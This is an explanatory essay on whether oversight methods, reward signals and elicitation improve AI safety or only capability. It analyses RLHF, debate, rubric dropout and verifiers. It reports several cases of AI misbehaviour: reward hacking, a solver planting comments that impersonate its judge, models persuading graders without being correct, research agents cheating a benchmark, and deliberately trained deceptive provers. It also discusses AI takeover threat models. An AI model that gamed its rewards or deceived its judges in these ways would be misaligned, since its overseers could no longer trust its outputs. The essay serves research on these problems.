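# Whether oversight, better reward signals and elicitation make AI safer or only more capable

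## The claim and the terms it needs

AI safety researchers study how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Much of their work is on supervising those systems better, rewarding them more accurately during training, or bringing out abilities they already have. This work matters because a system that ignores its instructions or gives wrong answers can hurt people. But some researchers, including some who work on safety, argue that these techniques only make a system better at whatever its developer trains it to do, whether or not that is safe. They conclude that a company could make steady progress on oversight, rewards and elicitation while its systems became more dangerous.

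### How developers train and supervise a model

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, by feeding it a vast quantity of text and adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts that text well. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model broad knowledge, but the model still follows instructions badly. Developers then refine it in post-training, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, each output gets a score called the reward signal, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review that over 100 independent experts helped write for policymakers, attributes recent gains in ability increasingly to post-training and to extra computation while a model is answering, and less to model size.

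In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward signal comes from people's preferences. People compare a model's outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict which output they would prefer, and developers train the language model to score well with the reward model. The method is useful because people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, as *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes. In mathematics or programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a verifier, a model or program that judges another model's output, for instance by running the code.

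RLHF serves both safety and commercial interests. If raters reward harmless answers, the model will give them more often. A freshly pretrained model is also erratic, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that RLHF for helpfulness makes it more usable. Both benefits depend on raters who can recognise good work and a reward model that represents their preferences accurately.

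Those assumptions weaken as tasks get harder. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge reliably unaided. In debate, AI systems argue against each other and a person picks the winner. In other methods, an AI gives the feedback, guided by written rules. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares two somewhat different problems that the term covers. Amodei and colleagues (2016) addressed how to make good use of limited human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) addressed how to supervise systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. A larger budget for raters would help with the first problem but do little for the second.

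Elicitation is prompting or training that brings out an ability a model already has. In the best-known example, adding the words "let's think step by step" to a question improved models' answers without any further training. Ordinary reinforcement learning may be closer to elicitation than it looks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) cites experiments in which reinforcement learning changed how a model used its existing reasoning abilities but added no new ones. The paper extends this to safety training, which it describes as making refusals more likely without removing the ability to produce harmful content, so the right trigger can bring that ability back. Because the cited experiments concerned reasoning, the extension to refusals is only a hypothesis on that evidence alone.

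### Target, goal and competence

Talk of what an AI "is trained to do" conflates its training target, its learned goal and its competence, which can differ. Suppose a driving instructor praises her pupil for keeping to the speed limit and checking his mirrors, and corrects him when he does not. The training target is the behavior she praises and demonstrates. In AI, the term covers whatever the developer rewards or demonstrates, good or bad. The learned goal is what the pupil actually comes to pursue. He may care about not hitting anyone, or only about satisfying whoever sits in the passenger seat, and the instructor cannot easily tell which while she is sitting there. Competence is how well he handles the car, whatever he wants to do with it.

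More lessons will make the pupil a better driver in either case. They would help him just as much if the instructor worked for a gang and wanted a getaway driver. The dual controls in her car are goal-agnostic, meaning they work equally well whatever her goal is. If the pupil learns to tilt his head towards the mirror without looking in it, he is reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

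A pupil plainly has wants, but it is less clear whether a language model does. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international meeting of scientists, cautions that nobody can directly inspect an AI system's goals, and that systems follow coherent principles only some of the time. "Learned goal" is therefore best taken as shorthand for what a model pursues across many situations, including ones its training did not cover.

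### The argument in steps

In these terms the argument is short.

1. Each technique takes a training target as an input.
2. The technique improves the system's performance at that target.
3. Nothing in the technique checks that the target is safe, or that the model has adopted it as its learned goal.
4. Improvement alone is therefore not evidence that the system is safe.

A recent oversight method makes the premises concrete. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, asked how to score an AI system on questions that no single expert can answer. They use specialists who can only rule answers out. A cardiologist may not know what a patient has, but she can often say that it isn't heart disease. Each question has K possible answers, and a specialist picked at random, who is responsible for just one of those answers, accepts or rejects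 it. Take the questions on which the specialist rejected an answer, and let q be the share of them on which the AI system avoided the rejected answer. Then

accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

is an unbiased estimate of how often the system is right. With four options and q at 0.9, the estimate is 0.7. The method costs more labels: at that accuracy it takes nearly four rejections to give as precise an estimate as one ordinary label stating the correct answer. Yin and colleagues then used the estimate as the score in an automated search for better designs of AI agents, and the agents' performance improved.

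The choice of questions and the specialists' verdicts set the target here, and the formula does not depend on what the questions are about. If a panel of toxicologists ruled out poisons for a poisoner, the estimate would be just as good and the agents just as useful.

*Security practices in AI development* (2025) takes a similar view of RLHF, describing it as a way to adapt a model to a domain, but one that cannot guarantee safety. By the paper's account, counting RLHF as a safety procedure requires assuming that the raters' preferences allow training to remove every unsafe capability the model inherited from pretraining. That is a high standard, since seat belts don't guarantee safety either, and few people would deny that they are safety equipment. The lack of a guarantee supports the premise about checking, but it doesn't show that RLHF fails to make models safer on average.

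That premise looks weakest for oversight, whose purpose is to check things. A verifier can check for deception as well as arithmetic errors, and if it did so reliably, developers would have some evidence about the model's learned goal. Someone who accepts the argument can answer that a person still has to decide what the verifier checks for, and that a verifier built from a language model may have learned a goal of its own. The disagreement is then about whether anyone can establish that the verifier is trustworthy without using another verifier.

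Incompetence can itself cause harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the medical questions they were asked. If a hospital's system aims at good advice, making it more competent makes it safer. Improvement is also some evidence of safety for a person who already knows that the developer chose a decent target and that the model adopted it. The argument is about what improvement shows to someone who doesn't know those things.

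### Three routes to harm

**A bad target.** Misuse is harm from a system that does what someone with bad aims trained or instructed it to do. *Position* (2026) argues that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a censor's toolkit. It calls their methods "dual-use technologies" that people already use for censorship and manipulation. The same methods that teach a model to refuse requests for bomb recipes can also teach it to refuse questions about a massacre. The paper builds on studies that documented censorship in particular models and regions, but it is less clear how much advances in alignment research add to that censorship.

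Developers can train an AI system toward a bad target without meaning any harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which AI systems that got feedback on their answers learned to persuade the people judging them, although the answers were right no more often than before. The developers wanted correct answers, but the feedback in effect rewarded persuasive ones. More accurate rewards directly address this kind of mistake, which is a good part of the case for working on them.

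A model can learn a different goal from the intended one even when the training target is sound. The same review describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still navigate the level, but it used that skill to pursue the wrong goal. A reward for reaching the coin would have been accurate throughout, and greater accuracy could not have revealed the problem, because the coin was always at that spot during training.

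More useful systems can speed up AI development before safeguards are ready, even if every target and every learned goal is benign. The blog post *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* makes this case against trying to improve the abilities that safety research most needs, such as reasoning about questions with no agreed right answer. Its author suspects that the same weaknesses hold back AI development in general, so fixing them would speed up both. Some safety work needs calendar time, such as campaigning for a pause or building technology to verify how others use their computing power, and faster progress leaves less of it. The author does not claim to know that the net effect is harmful, and says the conclusion would change given examples of researchers improving a narrow ability without finding a more general mechanism behind it.

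Blocking one of these routes can make another more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that a future AI that surpasses humans at virtually every cognitive task may well try to take power from humanity if it has goals its designers did not intend. They also argue that if such a system reliably does what its operators want, it gives operators with bad aims a tool of unmatched power. A would-be dictator could do little with a system that nobody can steer. They conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They think this tradeoff should be investigated case by case, because nothing in principle rules out methods that align a system without making it easier to misuse. Present-day systems may face the same tradeoff with lower stakes.

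### How widely researchers accept the claim

The Singapore Consensus makes a cautious form of the argument. Its new edition, which followed a second meeting in May 2026, has more than 100 contributors from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society. In the section on controlling highly capable systems, they write that scalable oversight techniques are "not uniquely useful for safety" and may make risks worse if developers use them to push capabilities beyond what people can reliably monitor. They also warn against "safetywashing", which means citing safety as the motive for work that brings safety no net benefit.

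The corresponding passage on scalable oversight in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* of 2025 contains no such warning. It raises only a technical doubt, that methods such as debate might not scale to superhuman systems. One likely reason for the change is that AI companies had since begun to hand oversight to AI. The 2026 edition describes internal models that automate safety evaluations, and it lists as a core gap that nobody has verified that the overseers are aligned. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a leading company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Both can be true if companies run AI monitors of their own design rather than the formal protocols that researchers study.

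The 2026 edition still recommends work on debate and other oversight methods, and it expects the results to contribute to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptably low. The phrase "not uniquely useful" allows that the research is useful, but it doesn't settle the differential effect of each technique, which is its effect on safety compared with its effect on competence.

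*Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* goes further, saying that scalable oversight looks "mostly like capabilities research", meaning research that makes systems more able. The line between capabilities and alignment research is disputed, though, because a single result can serve both. The post advises extreme caution with the defence that someone else will do the work anyway. It also describes a possible safety use, in which developers could require both unaided and AI-assisted human judges to approve a system before deploying it.

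### A strong claim and a weak one

People who call these techniques "just capabilities" may be making a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that the techniques change how well a model pursues its goals but never change the goals themselves. The weak claim is that the techniques don't necessarily make the goals safe. A developer can apply one, see it succeed by all of its own measures, and still end up with a dangerous system.

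A single sound experiment in which training changes a model's goals is enough to refute the strong claim. The change can be for better or worse, so reports that reward hacking spreads into wider misconduct count against the claim as much as reports that training makes a model more honest. Neither kind of report refutes the weak claim, which is all the numbered argument needs. To refute the weak claim for a given technique, researchers would have to show both that the technique stops working when someone gives it a dangerous target and that its success reveals whether the model has adopted the target it was given. Evidence that a technique usually makes systems safer when well-meaning developers use it would not refute the weak claim, but it would be a strong reason to use the technique.

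## How a better reward signal improves performance at any target

Reinforcement learning trains a model toward a target by scoring each of its answers. The rest of the procedure is the same whether the score measures the quality of medical advice or the effectiveness of propaganda, so a more accurate score makes the model better at either.

### The training loop

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used version of this loop. The model gives several answers to each prompt, and each answer receives a score. The training procedure subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Answers that end up above zero become more likely and the others less likely.

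Suppose a model answers a sum four times and gets it right once. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. These values determine how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of each answer. If all four answers were right, or all four wrong, every score would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from that prompt.

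Thousands of such updates can change a model so much that it writes text unlike any the reward model was trained on, which the reward model scores inaccurately. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward for drifting away from the starting model. Without the penalty, a model that they trained with an automatic scorer to continue stories cheerfully wrote gibberish full of phrases like "easily easily easily".

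### Where training leads

With the penalty in place, a formula gives the model that training would reach if it ran perfectly:

π*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

x is the prompt and y is one possible answer. π0(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives that answer, and π*(y|x) is the probability that the ideal trained model gives it. r(x,y) is the reward for the answer, and β (beta) is the strength of the penalty on drift. exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. ∝ means "is proportional to", so each probability is the right-hand side for that answer divided by the total of the right-hand sides for all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

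The formula follows from the penalty. With the penalty deducted, an answer is worth r(x,y) − β · log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)), where π is the model in training, so an answer loses value as its probability rises above its starting level. As long as one answer is worth more than another, training can gain by moving probability towards the more valuable one. The gains run out when all answers are worth the same, and solving for π at that point gives the formula. Real training may stop before reaching that point. Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between their models and the optimum after their usual amount of training, though more training largely closed it.

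In a simple example, a prompt has two possible answers, which the starting model gives equally often. The developer wants the first, so that answer gets a reward of +1 and the second gets −1. With β set to 0.5, multiplying each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) gives the first a weight of 0.5 × exp(2), or about 3.69, and the second a weight of 0.5 × exp(−2), or about 0.07. The trained model therefore gives the first answer 98.2% of the time.

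Now suppose that 30% of the labels are wrong, at random. The first answer earns +1 seven times in ten and −1 otherwise, which averages +0.4, and the second averages −0.4. The same sum now gives 83.2%. Other error rates work the same way:

| Labels that are wrong | Average reward for the intended answer | How often the trained model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1.0 | 98.2% |
| 10% | +0.8 | 96.1% |
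| 30% | +0.4 | 83.2% |
| 50% | 0 | 50.0% |
| 70% | −0.4 | 16.8% |
| 100% | −1.0 | 1.8% |

Labels that are always wrong carry as much information as labels that are always right, and they produce a model that gives the wrong answer 98.2% of the time. The target enters the formula only through the reward r, and a more precise r raises the probability of whichever answer has the positive reward. The starting model limits this effect, because an answer with a starting probability π0 of zero stays at zero whatever its reward, but the limit applies to harmful and useful answers alike.

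Rad and colleagues find the same dividing line by studying how the model changes during training. They define J as the share of right answers the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the grader misjudges 30% of each, J is 0.7 − 0.3, which is again 0.4. Their analysis predicts that training moves the model toward right answers when J is above zero and toward wrong answers when J is below zero. They tested this by corrupting the rewards of a small model as it learned to write Python code, and its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

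In the main analysis, which leaves out the drift penalty, a noisy grader slows learning but does not change the end result. With the penalty, noise also lowers final performance, because a weaker average reward does less to outweigh the penalty. A developer could raise the 83.2% back to 98.2% by lowering the penalty's weight, β, from 0.5 to 0.2, but this would let the model drift further from the starting model.

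A developer who knows the grader's error rates can correct the rewards directly. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes an experiment in which the grader accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of right ones. Subtracting 0.1 from every reward and dividing by 0.7 restores the average reward to 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. Models trained on the corrected rewards scored close to models trained on error-free rewards, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

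### The sign error of 2019

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in two different styles, using the same method with new instructions and labels for each. For the first style, human labellers saw four continuations at a time and picked the most "positive and happy" one. After training on about 5,000 of these choices, the model produced continuations that people preferred over the original model's 88% of the time. For the second, labellers picked the most "vividly descriptive" continuation, and people preferred the trained model's output 86% of the time.

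OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a bug, introduced when the code was reorganised, that reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced incoherent text, it says, but the bug also reversed the sign of the drift penalty. Training therefore favoured whatever the labellers would have rated lowest, while the penalty still kept the English natural. The labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even when its mood was cheerful. The model soon produced only sexually explicit text, which the paper calls "maximally bad output", however innocent the opening.

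The labellers correctly applied the rule about explicit text, which put such text at the very bottom of the scale, and the bug turned the bottom into the top. Had they ignored the rule, the reversed reward would probably have produced gloomy stories instead. The researchers were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem after the run had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop training, similar to the cord that Toyota factory workers can pull to stop the production line. This would have added a check outside the loop, with a person able to look at the text as well as the score.

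Another part of the project went wrong without a sign error. The team wanted good summaries of news articles and online posts, and told labellers to penalise inaccuracy. Copying sentences is an easy way to be accurate, and labellers can judge a summary quickly by checking for copying. The model ended up copying whole sentences 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred its news summaries to ones written by people 84% of the time, but the researchers disagreed with them. A reward model that predicted those labellers perfectly would not have helped. A "more accurate" reward model can be one that is closer to the labels or closer to what the developer wanted, and this kind of error calls for better instructions or more careful labellers.

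OpenAI presented the work as useful for both safety and capability. On safety, it argued that human feedback lets developers train on criteria such as "don't lie", which are hard to write as a program. This is an advantage over a crude automatic score, as long as the labellers can spot a lie. Researchers still dispute how much RLHF has sped up AI progress.

### What developers score, and how

An outcome reward scores only the final answer. It is easy to compute when a program can check the answer, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that it does not show which step of the reasoning caused a success or a failure. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) used an outcome reward to train Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on 250 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Its score on 198 harder questions rose from 0.54 to 0.60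 at the best checkpoint. This result comes from one training run, and picking the best checkpoint inflates it slightly.

Step-by-step rewards, also called process rewards, score the intermediate reasoning as well as the final answer. They give more feedback per answer and can locate a mistake. But *VeriGate* (2026) explains that the step scorer is itself a trained model, so it can be biased and the model in training can learn to game it. According to *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most training on checkable tasks still uses outcome rewards alone.

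Studies disagree on whether a more detailed reward improves performance. Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, trained a small model on school mathematics with several kinds of reward. The model solved 40% of 100 test problems when the reward scored little more than the final answer, 28% when it also gave credit for things like fluent text and visible reasoning steps, and 33% with mixtures of the two. With so few problems and one run for each reward, luck may explain part of the gap. But Sahoo also noticed that the model could earn credit by inserting words like "first" and "second" without any real logic connecting them.

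*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports the opposite result. A model can reach the right answer by a leap that its reasoning does not support, perhaps because it remembers the answer, and an outcome reward still gives it full credit. Scoring the whole line of reasoning against criteria written for each problem consistently beat outcome rewards. This result probably differs from Sahoo's because Sahoo's formula rewarded surface signs of reasoning, which are easy to fake, while problem-specific criteria are harder to satisfy without doing the mathematics.

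Developers have to choose how to score a model's outputs. One option is a checkable reward, which comes from a test with a definite result, such as running a program or comparing an answer with a key. Plesner and colleagues trained a Qwen model on simple programming problems, scoring each program by the share of unit tests (small automatic checks) it passed. The average score rose from 0.487 before training to a peak of 0.900. Some of that gain may come from better formatting, because programs lost points when their code was not laid out as required.

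They then replaced the tests with an AI judge that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 0.704 with one of 4 billion. Each judge had only one run, but the difference is large. It is the clearest measurement here of how much a better reward signal can improve performance.

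Random errors did much less damage. When Plesner and colleagues reversed all the test results for a prompt 30% of the time, the model lost about 2 points, and its performance fell sharply only at 40% and above. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many updates, but a judge with a blind spot makes the same mistake every time, and the model can learn to rely on that mistake. They did not show that this difference is why the smaller judge did worse, and their random errors were not meant to imitate blind spots.

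Many valuable tasks can't be scored by running a test. For these, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, and have an AI judge mark each criterion as met or unmet. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. *Rubrics as Rewards*, from the data company Scale AI, reports that the best variant of this method improved results on a set of health questions by up to 28% in relative terms, compared with simpler methods based on rating scales. Rubrics also let developers see which criteria produced a score, which is hard with a reward model that outputs a single number.

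### Checkable and open-ended tasks

The loop works for any target, but accurate scores are much easier to get for some targets than for others. A developer can check a million programs overnight, but nobody can check career advice at that scale, and some of it will take years to prove good or bad.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. They raise this when discussing whether AI could soon automate AI research. Most tests of that possibility use tasks where success is easy to verify, and AI has made rapid progress on them. In Kapoor and colleagues' first open-ended test, AI agents wrote research papers, and expert reviewers rejected them.

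Reward signals are a plausible cause of the gap, but probably not the only one, because long, untidy projects are hard for other reasons too. If they cause much of it, work on better rewards is less neutral in practice than the formula suggests. Each advance in checking helps most with the targets that people can now check. For example, training verifiers to check mathematical proofs makes models better at proofs but may do little for their honesty on questions with no agreed answer. A safety researcher could take this as a reason to work specifically on rewards for honesty and good judgement.

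### When scores rise and quality falls

An imperfect score can guide a model well for a while and then stop working. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked this at Scale AI in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions, using a cheap AI judge's rubric scores as the reward. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on questions from outside the training set. Both the cheap judge and a stronger judge from another company graded the answers. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, which made it too expensive to use for every training answer.

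At first both judges' scores rose, so the model was improving. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept climbing to 72%. The gap between the judges widened from 29 points to 44 over the run. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

Even if the stronger judge is harsher, a constant difference in strictness cannot make one curve fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues concede that the stronger judge's errors might change as the model changes, so they also looked at the answers. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to the science questions ran to the maximum length.

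The likely reason is that many rubrics shared generic criteria such as "well-organized". A model can satisfy that criterion on thousands of prompts by opening every answer with a neat bulleted summary, whatever the summary contains. Every training step rewarded this trick and so reinforced it.

Their fix, rubric dropout, leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step. All answers to the same prompt are graded with the same shortened rubric, so comparisons between them stay fair, and testing always uses the full one. A trick that satisfies a single criterion then earns reward only some of the time, while an answer that is better in most respects does well whichever criteria remain. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, presented it in September 2026 as a one-line change with almost no overhead.

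Leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, raising the stronger judge's average score late in training by up to 3 points on the medical questions and up to 7 on the science questions. At 60%, the medical results were slightly worse than with every criterion kept, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Dropping near-duplicate criteria as a group helped further, because otherwise a remaining duplicate could keep rewarding the same trick.

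Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. With the larger 8-billion-parameter model on the science questions, the score from the stronger judge fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points when dropout left out half the criteria. The two peaks were about equally high, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment would have gained most of the benefit without dropout. But to find that moment, the developer would need a better judge than the one that supplies the reward.

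The formula helps explain why such errors do so much harm. With β at 0.5, one undeserved point of reward multiplies an answer's weight by about 7.4. This hardly matters for an answer with a very low score, because its weight stays close to zero, but it can decide what the model does when the answer is already near the top. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion by theoretical analysis, tracing this kind of failure mainly to rewards that cannot reliably separate excellent answers from merely great ones.

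A stronger judge would remove only some of these errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates cases where the judge credits a criterion that the answer does not meet from cases where the rubric itself is inadequate. When the rubric is inadequate, even strong judges that follow it can favour answers that judges without a rubric rate worse overall. The GPT-2 summaries went wrong in the same way, because the score accurately reflected a standard that the developers did not want.

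For a hospital, rubric dropout is a safety improvement. At the end of the main comparison, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with half the criteria left out met 44% of the criteria about taking the patient's context into account, against 31% without dropout. Dropout may also improve safety indirectly, since some experiments suggest that models that learn to exploit their rewards go on to behave worse in other settings. But dropout selects criteria at random, regardless of their content. A model could exploit a rubric for persuasive disinformation in the same ways, so dropout should make a model trained on that rubric more persuasive too.

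## How AI-assisted oversight produces more capable systems

At Scale AI, the judge that could detect when training had gone wrong was too expensive to grade every answer. For harder tasks, there may be no better judge. AI-assisted oversight tries to improve the verdicts of a weak judge, either a person or a small model, with help from other AI systems. Better verdicts make a better reward signal, so when one of these methods works, the model in training becomes more capable.

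### Critique

A critic is a model that reads a task and a proposed answer and describes the answer's faults. The judge reads this criticism before scoring the answer. The instructions that tell the critic and the judge what counts as a fault set the target.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured how much a critic helps a judge on programming problems and abstract logic puzzles, where a program can check the answers. A stronger model wrote an answer and argued for it, the same model acting as critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In three of the five model pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points.

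Criticism made no difference in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that criticism helps only if the critic knows more than the judge and the judge checks what the critic says. One independent criticism gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

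Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Elasky and colleagues consider accepting wrong answers the more important error to fix, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model that bad reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. This slightly oversimplifies the training loop described earlier, which also makes a right answer less likely if it scores below its group's average.

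Earlier experiments summarised by Elasky and colleagues found that AI criticism helped people spot flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own answers were harder to criticise, so it is unclear whether critics will keep up with the models they criticise.

### Debate

In debate, two models criticize each other's claims, and each earns a reward that depends on a judge's verdict. This is meant to make false claims lose, because an equally able opponent is rewarded for exposing them. The developer sets the training target by writing the rule for winning, which the judge applies.

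Most tests of debate have used models that were not trained to debate, and the results have been mixed. Debate did well when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. The advantage shrank when the judge could also read the text, so part of it probably came from finding evidence rather than reasoning about it better.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model at Google DeepMind. As the solver, the model answered a competition-style mathematics problem, and as the critic, it argued that the solution was wrong. A smaller, fixed model judged eight times whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

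Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. For example, by the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without one, and then held steady. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. The steadiness may matter more than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

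In early trials of debate, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, which swayed the judge, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. They had also told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it was rewarded only when the judge voted against the solver.

The change that reduced reward hacking also made the model better at mathematics. Kenton and colleagues leave the question of whether debate can also reduce deception or scheming to future work.

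### Recursive reward modelling

Recursive reward modelling is meant for work too large for a person to judge in one go. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the approach as breaking a hard evaluation into simpler parts that people can supervise and then recombining them.

For instance, a developer who wants to judge reports on drug trials might first train models to check the statistics, citations and account of side effects, with people scoring each kind of check. People would then use those models to help score whole reports, and the developer would use the scores to train a reward model for report writing. That reward model could help people judge something larger, such as a plan for a series of trials.

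The process uses people's judgements of small pieces to produce a reward model for the whole. Those judgements shape what the system is trained to aim for, and so does somebody's choice, at each level, of which pieces matter. If nobody thinks to check who paid for the trial, checking everything else more accurately will not make up for it.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls it premature to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and step-by-step rewards for AI agents in production. Step-by-step rewards have worked well in mathematics, where a checker can often verify each step, but the steps in open-ended work can seldom be checked this way.

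### Training on a weak supervisor's labels

Weak-to-strong training gives the supervisor no help at all. A weak model labels some examples, and the developer trains a stronger pretrained model on those labels, hoping that it will pick up the task without copying its teacher's mistakes. Researchers use this to study a future in which people supervise systems more able than themselves. They usually measure success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

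gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is how well the student performs after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 75%, then the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, or 0.75 of the gap.

The student learns what to aim for from the teacher's labels, so it also learns the teacher's consistent mistakes. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved for a simplified mathematical model that a pretrained student can surpass its teacher but then stops improving at a limit set by the teacher's bias. This fits the finding that random grading errors do much less damage than flaws the judge consistently misses.

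In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to do this kind of training. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model then recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also recovered 0.94 of the gap on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code.

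The agents also cheated. One skipped the teacher and used the most common answer to each mathematics problem, because that answer was usually right. The researchers disqualified such entries, but the remaining methods may still have depended on quirks of the small models and datasets. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best ideas on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, in Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

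### Prover-verifier games

In July 2024, OpenAI published an early system that trained a model and its checker against each other in "prover-verifier games". The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other* explains that a strong model, the prover, solved primary-school mathematics problems, and a much weaker model, the verifier, judged the solutions. The prover alternated between a helpful role, in which it was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a sneaky role, in which it was rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. Training continued until the prover could no longer fool the verifier.

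OpenAI wanted solutions that people could follow. When it trained a model only for correctness, the solutions were so obscure that people made nearly twice as many errors judging them as they did judging solutions from the game.

The sneaky role shows that the training loop can be used for any target. The researchers changed one condition in the reward to train the prover to write convincing wrong solutions instead of clear right ones. They used those solutions to make the verifier more robust, but someone with worse aims could keep only the prover.

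In August 2025 the technology news outlet The Information called "universal verifiers" OpenAI's "secret weapon". Its article described how reinforcement learning works best when researchers can check answers quickly. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of its own verifier for mathematical proofs.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a model to write proofs. Because many proofs have no final number to check against an answer key, they trained a verifier to judge a proof without seeing a reference solution.

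To train a verifier for mathematical proofs, DeepSeek researchers collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model attempt them, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the attempts. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound one with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The verifier learned to list the faults it found in a proof and then score it. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematicians' score, so if it gave a 1 to a proof they had scored 0.5, its reward was 0.5.

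With this reward, a verifier that correctly gave a bad proof 0 could invent the faults it listed and still earn full marks. Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. They trained the meta-verifier on a set of the verifier's criticisms that mathematicians had scored.

The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the verifier's criticisms, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before. However, the verifier had been trained to raise those ratings, so some of the rise may be the kind of inflation that Scale AI saw with rubrics.

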